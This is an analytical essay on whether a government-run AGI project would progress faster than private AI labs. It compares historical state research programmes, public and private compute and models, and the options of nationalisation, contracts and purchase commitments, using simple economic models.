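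Kennedy chose the moon landing because it looked winnable. Before announcing it, he had asked for a space project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. The Soviet state ran its own moon programme, and its giant N1 rocket failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. Two states tried to land people on the moon in those years and one succeeded, but people cite only the success when they argue for state projects.

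### Wartime research contracts and Operation Warp Speed

In the next two cases, the state paid other organisations to do research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) directed much of America's research in the Second World War through contracts with universities and companies. It helped produce radar, better fuses for shells, and penicillin in large quantities. Much of this built on existing discoveries. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, and scientists at Oxford had already tried it on patients. The OSRD also had a customer that had urgent, specific needs and could test results in battle.

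It had failures too. It paid for a large effort to make penicillin by chemical synthesis, which did not succeed during the war. The army got its penicillin from companies that were growing the drug from mould at the same time.

Gross and Sampat (2023) found that places where the OSRD had funded more inventions went on to patent more in the same fields, and to have more high-technology companies and jobs, until at least the 1970s. NASA's spending produced no such local gain in productivity. One possible reason is that the OSRD supported many new technologies with civilian uses, at universities that kept training people in them. But the OSRD chose the strongest institutions, and some of those might have pulled ahead anyway. The result concerns long-run growth, so it doesn't show whether contracts produced radar sooner than another arrangement would have.

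The most recent case is Operation Warp Speed, which the American government launched in May 2020 to get COVID-19 vaccines quickly. The government committed about $18 billion, less than 0.1% of GDP. It supported six main candidates, which used three different technologies, and paid companies to make doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been thrown away. Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020.

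Here too, much of the science existed beforehand. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to target. Moderna's vaccine, developed with the NIH, entered human trials two months before the programme began. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech took no American government money for development, only a $1.95 billion order for doses. Their vaccine was the first that American regulators authorised. This suggests a government can speed up companies by promising to buy the result, at least when it can define what it wants. Two of the six candidates never reached the American market, which is the kind of waste Scherer's model predicts.

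### The programmes nobody cites

Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that people favour historical analogies with reassuring endings. This preference biases the evidence on speed, because famous crash programmes are mostly successes.

A fair sample would include the American attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which ran from 1946 to 1961 and cost about $1 billion. No aircraft flew on nuclear power. It would also include the search for an HIV vaccine. In 1997 President Clinton recalled Kennedy's moon speech and set a goal of developing one within ten years. The goal was as clear as Warp Speed's and the NIH spent heavily, but scientists did not know how to produce lasting protection against a virus that changes so quickly, and the ten years passed without a vaccine.

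The closest precedent for a state-run AGI effort may be Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began a ten-year programme with the country's largest electronics companies to build computers that could reason. At the start, it chose a method based on formal logic and special hardware. By the time the project ended, ordinary computers had improved so much that there was little demand for the special machines. Money and a national goal did not help much once the project had picked the wrong approach.

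Private failures are missing from the usual comparison as well, and they are harder to find because a company can drop a project without telling anyone. To avoid counting only the successes on either side, a historian would have to list projects when they start and later check how many met their original goal and date. Even Warp Speed would get a mixed score. It helped deliver working vaccines within a year but fell far short of its goal of 300 million doses by January 2021.

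## Comparing public and private AI development so far

The Manhattan Project and Apollo had no private rivals. In AI, companies spend far more than any government is known to.

### Spending and computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is more than the $185.9 billion the US government spent on research in all fields in 2024. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole of 2026. This expected total is about six times the peak spending of the Manhattan Project, scaled to today's economy.

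Capital investment overstates what companies spend on AI research because much of the equipment serves customers, so figures for a single lab are more useful. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $17 billion in revenue that quarter but made an operating loss.

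Analysts often measure computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic's at probably more than 1 million. El Capitan, the supercomputer that Livermore uses for nuclear weapons work, has about 44,500 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic needed to train AI. OpenAI had the equivalent of almost 40 El Capitans. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a larger machine for its Argonne laboratory, with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips. That would equal about 230,000 H100s, or about a seventh of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

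Governments had a much stronger position in 2019, when many of the leading machines, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, belonged to government and academic laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold, so the ratio of private to public capacity grew by half each year. The ratio was 4 to 1 in 2025, and one more year at the same rates would make it 6 to 1, a private share of about 86%.

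In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate that the dataset behind these shares covers 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they think the overall distribution is representative. Companies and armed forces keep some machines secret. But if the dataset covers 15% of capacity, governments would have to own 55% of everything outside it to have half of the total. That is hard to believe given how many chips companies are buying. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and whose hardware cost $7 billion.

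### Researchers' pay

The US government's main civil service scale caps basic pay at about $197,000 a year. OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee on top of salary, according to press reports, and Meta offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Contractor-run laboratories such as Livermore can pay more than the civil service, but they cannot offer shares.

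Some researchers accept lower pay to work in government. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at a fraction of what the labs pay. It needed far fewer people than a project to build a leading model would, and it offered work that the labs did not.

A government could afford to match private pay. A thousand researchers at $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, which is less than 0.3% of what the four big companies plan to invest in 2026. Hiring on that scale would also raise what every employer has to pay researchers. The harder problem is political, because Congress would have to let hundreds of public employees earn five times as much as the president.

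### Publicly funded models

Several governments have paid for language models, and their results allow a rough comparison with private ones. The usual measure of the effort behind a model is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. For most language models it is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24, operations.

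The table applies this formula to six models. "Private lead in compute" is the largest known private training run of the time divided by the public one. It relies partly on outside estimates, because companies often keep these figures secret. "Time behind" is the age of the private model that had a similar score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Public backer | Released | Compute (10^24 operations) | Private lead in compute | Time behind |
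|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | France | July 2022 | 0.4 | 6 times | At least 2 years |
| Falcon 180B | Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 3.8 | 6 times | 10 months |
| FORGE | US (Oak Ridge) | November 2023 | 0.04 | 500 times | Not comparable |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | November 2024 | 0.17 | 300 times | At least 2 years |
| Falcon-H1 34B | Abu Dhabi | May 2025 | 3.7 | Over 100 times | About 2 years |
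| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | September 2025 | 6.3 | 80 times | Almost 3 years |

The degree of public control varies. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute built both Falcon models itself. About a thousand volunteer researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built BLOOM, and France gave them about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. A German consortium built Teuken with about €14 million of federal money. Oak Ridge trained FORGE on scientific articles, so a test of general knowledge would not be a fair measure of it.

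Of the public models, Falcon 180B came closest to the private labs. Two years later, Apertus used less than twice as much compute as Falcon 180B, while the largest private training run had grown more than twentyfold. Europe's next big public project, OpenEuroLLM, started in 2025 with €37.4 million shared among about 20 organisations.

The last column probably makes the public models look better than they are. By 2025 the best private models had come close to full marks on MMLU, so companies were competing on harder tasks, such as writing software for hours without help. A public model that matched an old private one on MMLU could still be much further behind on those harder tasks.

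### Small budgets or public management?

A model built with an eightieth of the leader's compute would lag behind regardless of who managed the project. Finding out whether public management also matters requires comparing models that used similar amounts of compute.

Meta's Llama 3 70B is a good comparison for Apertus because it has the same number of parameters and was trained on about the same number of tokens. Meta released it 17 months before Apertus, yet it scored about 80% on MMLU, compared with about 70% for Apertus. DeepSeek-V3, which a private Chinese lab released in December 2024, scored 88% with about half of Apertus's compute. A shortage of compute for the final training run therefore explains only part of Apertus's lag.

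Some of the remaining gap came from the Swiss team's choices. The team left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training, even when they opted out after the text was collected. About 40% of the training data was in languages other than English, with more than a thousand languages included. MMLU is in English, so it doesn't measure the model's ability in other languages. The team also published its data and methods, which most companies don't do.

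Openness alone need not make a model inefficient to train, though. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMo 2 32B in March 2025 with its data and methods. The model scored about 75% on MMLU with a fifth of Apertus's compute, although it focused on English.

Experience also matters, and it costs money to gain. Meta had already trained two generations of Llama. DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million for V3 covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. The Swiss programme had a little over 10 million hours of chip time for all its projects, and the final run for Apertus took about 6 million of them, which left little for trying out ideas. A small budget can therefore put a developer at a disadvantage even when its final run is as large as a competitor's.

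Apertus matched the first ChatGPT model, which was then 33 months old. If it had been as good as DeepSeek-V3, it would have matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then 16 months old. By this rough calculation, about half of the lag came from having less compute than the leading labs, and the other half from everything else, including the choice of data, experience and management. DeepSeek is a demanding benchmark for Apertus, because it got more from its chips than most private labs did.

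The Falcon models give the best evidence on management, because the same state institute built both Falcon 180B and the later Falcon-H1 34B. Falcon 180B was trained with 4.5 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out two months earlier, but scored only slightly higher. In the institute's own tests, Falcon-H1 34B roughly matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with about half the compute, though the institute had eight more months of published research to draw on than Alibaba did. The institute was state-owned throughout, so state ownership can't be the whole reason for the poor result in 2023.

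None of these projects tried to build the best model in the world. They show that small public teams produce usable models some years behind the leaders, but they are weak evidence about what a government would achieve with $50 billion a year.

### Private and state-backed labs in China

China allows a closer comparison, since private and state-backed organisations there build models under the same American restrictions on chip exports. The United States had about 75% of the computing capacity covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China had 15%.

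China's early leader was a state-backed institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. The model used only a small share of them at a time, so the number was less impressive than it sounded, and few people went on to use the model. Since 2024 China's leading models have mostly come from companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which was funded by a hedge fund. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work built on Alibaba's Qwen3.

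This fits the older finding that private Chinese firms get more patents per yuan of research spending than state firms do. How much ownership contributed is still hard to say because neither side publishes its full research budget.

The companies have also benefited from state support. Tang Jie, who led Wu Dao, co-founded the AI company Zhipu, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, also worked on Wu Dao. Funds run by several local governments own shares in Zhipu, and cities subsidise companies' use of computing centres. Comparing finished models gives the companies all the credit for skills that people partly gained in a state-backed project.

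### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, led by the US Department of Energy, is the largest current public effort in AI research. It aims to use AI to speed up science, for example in the search for new materials, and building AGI is not among its goals. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications.

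Most of the projects are small. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that a $293 million call for research teams required or encouraged industry partners. If all of that money went to the 278 teams, each received about $1 million on average. Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits among the participants.

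In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD promised $1 billion and $500 million, and OpenAI promised $200 million. The pledges come to almost 50 cents for each dollar that the agencies had committed by July. That overstates what the companies will spend, because a credit for $100 of computing costs less than $100 to provide, especially if the chips would otherwise have been idle. The pledges also aren't clear evidence of crowding in, because they don't show that the companies will do any more research of their own.

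The companies have commercial reasons to take part. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, quotes an executive who expects the investment to bring in revenue. Scientists who learn to work with one company's models may keep buying them, and chipmakers can hope to supply the next public supercomputer.

Public researchers on Genesis rely on private models, whereas in the race for the human genome a private company relied on data from a public project. Using private models makes sense for science, because a chemist at Argonne gains more from the best available model than from waiting for the laboratory to train a worse one. But it gives the government little practice in building leading models. Even if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be less than 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in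 2026.

### AI as a research input

AI labs' own models are now a main input to AI research, alongside money, chips and people. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on the company's unreleased models.

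METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that progress on an index combining many tests has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

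Readers can't check the strongest evidence because Anthropic removed most of it from the public version. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. If it is right, a government starting its own project would lack information that could speed up its work.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But labs also use compute to test ideas before they train a model. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share of the speed-up below half.

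Tadepalli uses a model much like the production functions that economists apply to other research:

progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI, and computing means the capacity available for experiments. If a private lab's best internal model made its researchers four times as productive, the lab would make 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as much progress as before with the same computing. A state laboratory with equally good researchers and the same computing, but no such AI, would progress less than half as fast. To catch up, it would need four times as many researchers or 5.4 times as much computing.

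The real effect on labour may be larger. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI speeds up only the search for better methods. She adds that progress also depends on training compute, and that the search needs experiments as well as people. AI may therefore have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold for overall progress to double. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, so the agreement between the two numbers is weak support for either.

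A state laboratory could close part of the gap by buying access to the models that companies sell, but companies use their newest models internally before they sell them, and may never sell some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is much harder to see in public models alone. If the models on sale made the state laboratory's staff 2.5 times as productive, the private lab in the example would still progress about 30% faster, since (4/2.5)^0.55 is 1.3.

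Even when a model is on sale, buying access may not be enough for a state AGI project. The big American labs' standard terms forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones, so the project would need the labs' permission to use the models for its main task.

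## Estimating whether a state-run AGI effort would outpace private labs

A government could negotiate an exemption from the labs' terms, change the law or take over a company, so its prospects depend heavily on which kind of project it chooses.

### Four forms of state effort

- The government could set up a new laboratory beside the companies, with its own staff and data centres. The closest evidence comes from existing government laboratories, Chinese state-owned firms and publicly funded language models.
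- It could nationalise labs or force them to merge. Studies of companies that changed owner are relevant, but they mostly follow firms out of state hands, not into them.
- It could contract with one existing lab to build AGI. NASA's contracts with Boeing and SpaceX are the best guide, along with the evidence on soft budgets.
- It could promise to buy AGI, or steps towards it, from any company that delivers. Pfizer developed its COVID-19 vaccine with an order of this kind.

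A purchase commitment leaves the companies in charge, so it is an alternative to a state-run effort. A contract with one lab counts as state-run only if the government directs the work closely.

Proposals for the government to own shares in AI companies don't fit neatly into any of these. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), criticises Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his proposal. Shares change who gets the profits, but not necessarily who directs the research.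 They can still lead to control, though. Thierer notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant.

### The budget a state would need

A simple model shows how money, efficiency and prices combine:

effective input = budget × relative efficiency ÷ input prices

speed = (effective input)^d

Relative efficiency is 1 for a private lab, and input prices are 1 before the state starts buying. The exponent d is below 1 if each extra dollar adds less than the last. With d = 0.5, a project needs four times the effective input to go twice as fast.

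The value 0.5 is an assumption. In Tadepalli's formula for AI progress, the exponent on computing alone is 0.45, so 0.5 is about right for a state that can buy chips but can't find more researchers. If the state could expand both together, the formula would imply no diminishing returns.

If the state and the lab pay the same prices, the state matches the lab's speed when its budget equals the lab's budget divided by the state's relative efficiency, whatever the value of d. The table uses efficiency ratios from the comparisons of Chinese firms and from NASA's estimates for Falcon 9, and assumes that the private lab spends $50 billion a year.

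| Source of the ratio | State's relative efficiency | Break-even budget | In dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, extra output per yuan (0.12 against 0.16) | 0.75 | 1.3 times | $67 billion |
| Falcon 9, revised estimates | 0.28–0.49 | 2.0–3.5 times | $100–180 billion |
| Chinese firms, patents per yuan (0.19 against 0.51) | 0.37 | 2.7 times | $134 billion |
| Falcon 9, first estimates | 0.10–0.23 | 4–10 times | $220–510 billion |

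None of these ratios comes from AI, and the Falcon 9 figures rest largely on the analysts' own assumptions. The table is useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on the ratio, which nobody knows for AI.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would equal $122 billion a year today. That is 2.4 times the budget of the lab in the example. At a relative efficiency of 0.75, the state would have 1.8 times the lab's effective input, but at 0.37 it would have only 0.9 times as much.

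Even in the favourable case, diminishing returns reduce the state project's advantage. With d = 0.5, having 83% more effective input makes it only 35% faster. If the lab is six years from AGI, the state project would need 4.4 years, so it would finish after the lab if it started two years late.

If the state started two years late, it would have to do six years of the lab's work in four years to finish at the same time. That requires 1.5 times the lab's speed and 1.5^(1/0.5), or 2.25, times its effective input. The break-even budget rises to 3 times the lab's spending using the Chinese output figures, 6 times using the patent figures, and 10 to 23 times using the first Falcon 9 estimates. This assumes that the state project starts with everything the lab knew two years earlier, which favors the state when labs keep their methods secret.

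### Finishing first and finishing sooner

A government might want to reach AGI before the companies do, or it might want AGI to arrive sooner, whoever builds it. A state project could beat the companies without making AGI arrive sooner, because it would compete with them for chips and staff.

Suppose five private labs each spend $50 billion a year and are six years from AGI. A state laboratory enters immediately and spends $120 billion a year, raising total spending from $250 billion to $370 billion. If the supply of chips and researchers is fixed, their prices rise by 48%. Each private lab can then buy only 68% as much, which lowers its speed to 82% of what it was.

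| State's relative efficiency | State finishes after | Labs finish after | Effect on arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.4 years | 7.3 years | 7 months sooner |
| 0.50 | 6.7 years | 7.3 years | 8 months later |
| 0.37 | 7.7 years | 7.3 years | 16 months later |

In the middle row, the state reaches AGI first, but AGI arrives later than if the government had stayed out. If the state laboratory in the top row needed two years to get started, and prices rose only then, the private labs would reach AGI first, after 6.9 years, which is again later than if the government had stayed out.

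A fixed supply is the worst case. Chipmakers can produce more when demand rises, as the rapid growth of private computing capacity shows. If prices rose by only 24%, the state in the middle row would finish in 6.1 years and the delay would almost disappear. The supply of experienced researchers is likely to respond more slowly than the supply of chips. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI* argues that AI engineers are as scarce as the hardware and harder to replace. It also predicts that politicians will fight over where the data centres go, which would lower the state's relative efficiency.

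Governments have some advantages in obtaining scarce inputs. Berg and Ho estimate that the largest national project they consider would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power stations of over 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. But gas plants already planned for 2027 would supply 8.8 gigawatts, and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president put national-security orders ahead of others. If the government also used its powers to get chips before other buyers, it could do so without paying more, and the labs would have to wait.

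A state project could also win if the government held the private labs back. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, explains that the company could in practice comply only by withdrawing them altogether. Willison (2026) posted an argument that labs earn back much of the cost of a model in the few months after its release, so each week of delay leaves less money for the next model. Repeated orders like this could slow the labs enough to put a state project ahead.

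### What a merger would gain from pooled computing

A state that forced the labs to merge would get the chips they already have without bidding against them. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American AI computing would give the largest project four to five times as much as it has now. Since the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, they conclude that pooling alone would bring larger models forward by about a year.

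In their more ambitious estimate, the government adds new money, spending $244 billion a year for three years, about the share of GDP that NASA received at the peak of Apollo. Assuming chips keep improving, that would pay for a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A separate calculation, based on forecasts of Nvidia's sales, gives 3 × 10^29. They settle on 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend.

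Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest about three times that $244 billion budget in 2026, so an Apollo-sized programme would no longer far exceed what companies invest anyway. Berg and Ho also assume strong political support and leave out the project's effect on chip prices. They point out that a large jump in scale requires sequential test runs, which money can't speed up much.

Pooling is still the state's best route to a faster project. With 4.5 times the effective input and d = 0.5, a merged project would be 2.1 times as fast as the leading lab is now. Its relative efficiency would have to fall to 0.22 to cancel the gain. At 0.37, the figure from Chinese patents, it would still be 30% faster than the leading lab. A merger could therefore bring AGI forward even if it wasted much of its resources.

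That calculation assumes all the pooled chips do research, but many of them now serve customers, and a government that switched them to research would lose that revenue. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, also expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive (*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, 2024). China might respond by merging its own labs, or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Forethought concludes that the net effect on speed is unclear.

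Thierer's objection to nationalisation is most convincing here. He describes markets as a way to discover which ideas work, and expects state ownership to replace that process with political decisions about which technical solutions to develop. Suppose five labs each take a different approach to a hard problem, each with a 20% chance of solving it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If a merged project pursued only two of the approaches, each would need a 43% chance to do as well, so the extra computing power would have to more than double each approach's chance of success.

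The loss from merging the labs would be smaller if they are all trying much the same thing. Schneier and Sanders (2026) remark in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the best models largely perform and behave alike. But labs with similar products can still invest in different research approaches. In the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a leading lab, attributes OpenAI's strength in mathematics and science in early 2026 to its early investment in models that reason at length before answering. A merged project could keep rival teams, as the Manhattan Project did, but its managers would have to keep funding approaches they expected to fail.

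### Whether the staff would stay

In a June 2026 Marginal Revolution post, *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, Cowen lists limits on what the US government can do to the labs. The government needs the companies to stay in business and ahead of China, and the companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. Cowen also asserts that the government could not run the companies effectively if it nationalised them. The post gives no argument for this, but TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an earlier column, reports that Cowen's case against nationalisation rests on organisational capacity, not ideology.

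jhallard describes how that capacity might disappear. In an invented scenario, the government forces a lab to remove restrictions from its model. The staff comply but stop working late, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave, which forces their teams to reorganise. Investors become nervous, so the lab struggles to pay for computing it has already ordered. The government guarantees the debts and in return demands board seats, reports and classified work. It ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

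This is a thought experiment, but there is some evidence that money alone doesn't recreate a good team. jhallard observes that Meta had still not rejoined the best American labs by early 2026, despite its huge pay offers.

Losing researchers would matter less if the government had merged the labs than if it had taken over just one. In Tadepalli's formula, a single lab that lost half its research labour would progress 68% as fast as before. A merged project with 4.5 times the leading lab's computing could match that lab's present speed with 29% as much research labour. It could therefore lose many researchers and still keep that pace, unless they included the few whose judgement it most needed. jhallard thinks the most valuable researchers would be the most likely to leave, because many are already rich and care more about the mission than about pay.

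Automated research would loosen this limit, because a government would no longer have to persuade hundreds of specialists to stay if AI did most of the work. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee automated research. The second lab would resemble a defence contractor, which governments have long experience of managing. A government could wait until staff had lost most of their bargaining power and then take control. METR's finding that AI already accounts for much of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that this automation has begun, although a small group of people may remain essential for a long time.

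Automation would help a new government laboratory much less than it would help private labs, which own the models that do the research. Suppose a private lab is six years from AGI at its current speed, but AI doubles its speed after two years, so it finishes in year four. To finish at the same time, a state laboratory that starts in year two would have to do in two years what would take the private lab six at its current speed. With d = 0.5, that would require nine times the private lab's current effective input, or 2.25 times if the state laboratory had equally good AI. A government that nationalised the private lab would also get its AI.

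### Arguments for and against public control

Many supporters of public control don't expect a state-run effort to be faster than private labs. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, treats nationalisation as a question of sovereignty. AI companies have compared their technology to the atomic bomb and used national security to argue for public support. Ackerman argues that if they are right about its power, a democracy can't leave it in the hands of a few very rich owners, and that if they are wrong and their finances collapse, the public should not have to rescue them.

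Ackerman would pay the owners nothing. In an earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he proposes using the Defense Production Act but admits it has limits. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, and a year later Congress let the power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman suggests the government could instead impose contract terms that leave the companies almost nothing.

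Compensation also affects speed. Seizing a lab without payment would make its employees' shares worthless and give them a strong reason to leave. Buying it for $1 trillion would cost as much as eight years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, before the government had paid for any new research. But unlike a research budget, the payment would buy a business with equipment and revenue.

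Schneier and Sanders argue for a form of public ownership that would deliberately slow AGI development. They propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if investors abandon them. The laboratories would pay staff on civil service scales and train fewer models. Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as the wrong goal and want the laboratories to make AI more useful, so evidence that governments are slow at building leading models would hardly count against their plan.

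The security argument has more to do with the race. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, a private lab that finishes first may gain very little, because a rival can steal the result. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the demand for a government AGI project to take hold around 2026 or 2027. The Genesis Mission has goals other than building AGI. Some industry leaders are sympathetic to a government AGI project. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project".

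Forethought accepts that one project would be easier to protect from theft than several, but expects China to try harder to steal from it. The government could also help several labs protect themselves. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. No competitor would have the skills to expose abuses, and a small group might use the AI to seize control of the state.

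Thierer fears that officials who own AI companies will influence what their models tell people. Cowen, in a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI will itself become the danger. These objections become stronger if a state project would be fast and capable, so a high estimate of the state's efficiency wouldn't much reassure someone who worries about concentrated power.

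### Hiring one lab or buying from any of them

A contract would let a lab keep its managers, its shareholders and most of its working habits, so its efficiency might barely fall. If the state doubled the budget of a lab that spends $50 billion a year, and input prices stayed the same, the lab would progress 41% faster with d = 0.5. If the lab cut its own spending by the amount of the contract, it would not speed up. Existing contracts are far too small to have such an effect. Forever Wars reports that in 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, less than half a percent of the budget in the example.

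The government would also have to choose the right lab. Suppose only one of five labs has an approach that will lead to AGI, and the state can give $50 billion to one lab or $10 billion to each. Equal shares make the successful lab about 10% faster, while a single contract makes it 41% faster if the government has chosen it and no faster otherwise. The single contract gives the larger average gain only if officials have more than a 23% chance of choosing correctly, which is only slightly above the 20% chance they would have by choosing at random.

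Favouring one company could also weaken the others. In jhallard's scenario, the state backs a compliant lab that has fallen behind, its rivals give up because they can't match its resources, and the favoured lab then slows down because it no longer has serious competition. The AI Now Institute argues that promoting a national monopoly does not necessarily make a country more competitive. Neither estimates the size of the effect, though NASA's experience with Boeing illustrates the risk when a government has few alternatives.

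With a purchase commitment, a government does not have to choose a lab in advance. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* proposes copying the American vaccine programme, and the Alexander Hamilton Society notes that President Roosevelt armed the country in the Second World War by working with Detroit's factories rather than nationalising them. But AGI is much harder to specify in a contract than vaccines or tanks.

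A purchase commitment speeds up research only if it makes success noticeably more profitable. Warp Speed's $18 billion is roughly Anthropic's current quarterly revenue, and labs that already expect enormous sales would hardly change their plans for another $18 billion. A commitment might do more for work that few private customers would pay for, such as protecting models from foreign spies.

### Secrecy and the social return

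The effect of secrecy depends on the form of the state effort. Suppose there are five equal labs, and the published work of each of a lab's four rivals helps it as much as a 10% rise in its own effective input. Each lab then has 1.4 times the effective input it would have alone. If the government classified the whole field but left the labs separate, each would lose that extra input, and with d = 0.5 its speed would drop by 15%. A lab six years from AGI would need about 13 more months. If the government merged the labs, their researchers could share everything with each other, unless security rules divided them into groups that could not talk.

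Lawfare published an argument that trying to keep AGI knowledge secret would fail and hold back American progress, and that Apollo's openness is a better model than the Manhattan Project's secrecy. The 10% in the example is invented, and no one has measured how much leading labs still learn from each other. If they learn little because they already keep their best methods secret, they would lose less from classification.

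Openness is also one reason why a social return of 140 to 210% on public research does not mean a state project would be faster. The social return includes everyone's gains, but a race depends on how much progress the project itself makes. Advocates sometimes cite the government's record of funding innovation to argue for publicly run AI, as in a passage Lockwood quotes in notes on the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's case for public AI.

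A state lab could have a high social return and still progress slowly. Suppose a private lab spends $10 billion and makes ten units of progress, each worth $0.55 billion a year to society. Its social return is 55%. A state lab spends the same amount and makes only five units, but it publishes methods that many industries can use, so each unit is worth $3.42 billion a year. Its social return is 171%, yet it progresses half as fast as the private lab.
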